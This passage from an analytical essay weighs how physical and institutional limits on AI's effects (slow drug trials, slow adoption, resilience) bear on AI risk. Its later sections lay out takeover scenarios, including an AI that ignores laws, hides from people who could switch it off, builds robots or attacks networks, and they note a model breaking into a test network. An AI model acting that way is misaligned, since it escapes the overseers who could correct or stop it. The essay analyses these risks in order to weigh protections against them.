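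The six-year delay also applies to each project separately, so it doesn't limit how many can run at once. A thousand teams with enough laboratories and builders could start together and all finish in year six. Amodei relies on this when he expects far more discoveries per decade without expecting any single experiment to go faster. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical about 100 years of progress in one year, which would leave almost no time to try again after a failed experiment.

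### A drug found with AI

A drug designed with AI can still take years to test and approve. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein it targets, and generative AI designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. Patients take the drug for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if things go well.

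Even if every patient had started on the first day and regulators had decided on the last, the trial would have taken a year. Faster thinking can't shorten that year, because the trial has to show what the drug does over 52 weeks. The other two or three years include recruitment, data analysis and regulatory review. AI could speed up some of this work, but patients still have to agree to take part.

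Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) gives a planned enrollment of 320 patients. A trial of a drug with three times the effect could be equally reliable with about 36, whom doctors could recruit much sooner. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works, as they did with the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which were approved in nine months.

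Rentosertib is just one drug, and AI improved only the early steps of its discovery. Its history shows that speeding up those steps doesn't by itself shorten the trial, but it is weak evidence about what would happen if AI found drugs that worked much better than current ones.

### Power and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions than on laboratories. They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people's power comes more from tools and organizations than from their brains. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) concludes that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of an institution that is slow to change is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm from the delay. Someone with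 a cleverer plan for modernizing it would still need the authority and money to carry it out.

They divide the path from a new ability to its effects on society into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with it, and finally organizations, professions and laws adapt. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, expects the last stage to take decades. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their large steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else, which did not work well. It took 40 years to get the benefits, which came from rearranging the whole factory, since electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it.

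Narayanan and Kapoor often cite how few people used reasoning models at first. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Even among paying customers the figure was below 7 percent, Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly. But he and Kapoor acknowledge that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product change was enough to remove that barrier. Air traffic control has no equivalent of that change, so a good theory of adoption has to distinguish barriers that are only habits from those that involve law, money or authority.

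The comparison with electricity also has a weakness, because a human-level AI, unlike an electric motor, could design the factory it will work in. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that such systems might adapt to each workplace, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow their own adoption. Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement and were disappointed.

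A human-level AI could rewrite a hospital's procedures and train its staff, but it couldn't change the law on who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. It might spread fastest through new companies, which have no old procedures to replace. Competition from them could force older companies to change in much less than 40 years, at least in lightly regulated industries.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

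Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, since their original essay of April 2025. That summer, Narayanan said that even this would not be an exception to the usual pattern. In their guide of September 2025, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan told an AI conference that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

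They have also agreed with some of their leading critics on a test of their view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build and deploy "strong" artificial general intelligence within the next decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also revised their explanation of why AI seems to spread so fast. They first dismissed this impression as a cognitive bias, but now think it has a real cause. Families in the 1990s got the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections faster. AI companies can give a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once, who all immediately have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption only slightly faster, because most people still decide not to use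 most of what they are offered.

### Business use and productivity

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

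AI's effect on profits and the economy is harder to find. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. The journalist Derek Thompson noted in the spring that economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5 percent. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

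These figures are consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stays flat or falls before it rises because companies first spend time and money on retraining and reorganizing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that the evidence is mixed, since people have adopted AI unusually fast but the economy as a whole shows no clear effect.

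The figures are also a poor guide to human-level AI, because current models still fail at many ordinary office tasks. Perhaps only 16 percent of employees use AI daily because employers are slow to change, in which case daily use should keep rising gradually whatever the models can do. But if the reason is that AI isn't yet good enough at the other employees' work, daily use should jump when the models improve.

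### Resilience

In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that bottlenecks delay AI's bad effects as well as its good ones. This is true of harms that come through ordinary adoption, such as mass unemployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that it is much less true of deliberate attacks. An attacker doesn't have to persuade a board, retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator.

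Their case for safety therefore rests instead on what they call resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. After worms began spreading through the early internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. For years, automatic tools have found flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders could test their own systems from the inside.

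Those tools are an imperfect precedent for AI agents because they only find flaws, and a skilled person then has to turn a flaw into an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra did that second step unaided in AISI's test. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a smooth transition. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that governments have invested too little in protecting them.

They would rather spend money on this than try to stop dangerous models from spreading. Nuclear treaties can work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. They think AI has no comparable bottleneck, and that a strict ban on spreading it might gain only a few months before other developers caught up.

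Resilience also has to spread through slow institutions. If half of all hospitals take more than three months to install a fix, an attacker who can exploit the flaw within a day has three months to attack those hospitals. The reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give for organizations adopting AI slowly also suggest that organizations will adopt defenses slowly. They partly concede this when they blame the US government's poor record on its cumbersome procedures.

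### Fields with little waiting

Some kinds of work have very few physical delays. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's network in less than a day, because it didn't have to wait for anything in that test to grow, be shipped or be approved. Financial markets are even faster. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before staff could stop it.

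Institutions can deliberately add delays to fast fields. US stock exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, which gives people time to check whether something has gone wrong. Banks could delay unusual payments, and companies could require a person to approve major changes to their software. These delays also slow legitimate activity, so companies will be tempted to remove them.

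An AI can write persuasive messages quickly, but people take time to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI could commit fraud on a large scale without superhuman skill. If one message in 10,000 succeeds, sending 100 million will defraud 10,000 people. Swinging a national election is harder because it requires changing far more minds by a fixed date.

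### Building and breaking

Causing harm often takes fewer steps than building something useful. A hospital needs power, water, staff, medicines and records at once, so an attacker can close much of it by cutting off one of them. A drug maker has to run trials to show that a new drug is safe and effective, but someone who wants to hurt people has no reason to run them.

Causing harm can still involve physical steps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialized equipment and practical skills that people don't learn from text. AI could help with the planning, but suppliers can refuse suspicious orders and governments can track dangerous materials. Strengthening these existing obstacles doesn't require slowing AI down.

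After an attack of this kind, delays in the outside world mostly hurt the defenders, who have to wait for a vaccine. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months, but even that is a long time in a fast epidemic.

### Robots and rule-breaking

Robots could remove some of the physical delays. A laboratory robot can work around the clock, though the cells it tends grow no faster. Robots could also help build factories, including factories for more robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, a million would become about a billion in ten years. Growth on that scale would be fairly visible, since it would require mines, power stations and very large buildings.

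Human rules are a different kind of limit because an AI might break them. Amodei includes them on his list assuming that a well-behaved AI would obey the law, and says that an AI with other aims would return the discussion to risk. A company waits for a regulator's decision because it fears fines and lawsuits. An AI that ignored the rules could skip that wait, and slow adoption by law-abiding companies would not hold it back. It would still have to wait for slow physical processes and hide from people who could switch it off.

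Slow adoption would still give people some protection from such an AI, because it would have less to seize if people still operate the power grid and approve large payments. This protection will shrink as adoption proceeds and will be weakest in the industries that adopt AI fastest.

### Which catastrophes the limits affect

Physical limits make the fastest kinds of takeover much less likely. Real inventors need several attempts, whereas in Yudkowsky's story about the slow aliens, humanity's whole plan works the first time. An AI that planned to do without people would also need many robots first, and building them would probably take years, during which people might notice and respond. The same limits make it unlikely that AI could put most people out of work within months.

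Physical and institutional limits do little to prevent attacks on systems that already exist. An AI could attack computer networks and payment systems, or exploit people's trust in messages, without using a laboratory. Such attacks are much more likely to cause enormous financial losses than mass deaths, because most deaths would come from long failures of power, water or medical care, which engineers would be working to repair.

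An engineered epidemic falls in between, because physical obstacles would hinder its makers before its release and its victims afterward. A takeover that relies on human allies and existing weapons also falls in between. It would not have to wait for new technology, but it would need people to carry out orders, and they take time to recruit and may change their minds.

Slow adoption would delay a gradual loss of human influence but not prevent it, since the loss would come from adoption itself. If the change took 30 years, people would have time to write laws reserving some decisions for humans. But they would have to pass those laws while AI was making their companies richer and their governments more efficient, and before they lost the power to do so.
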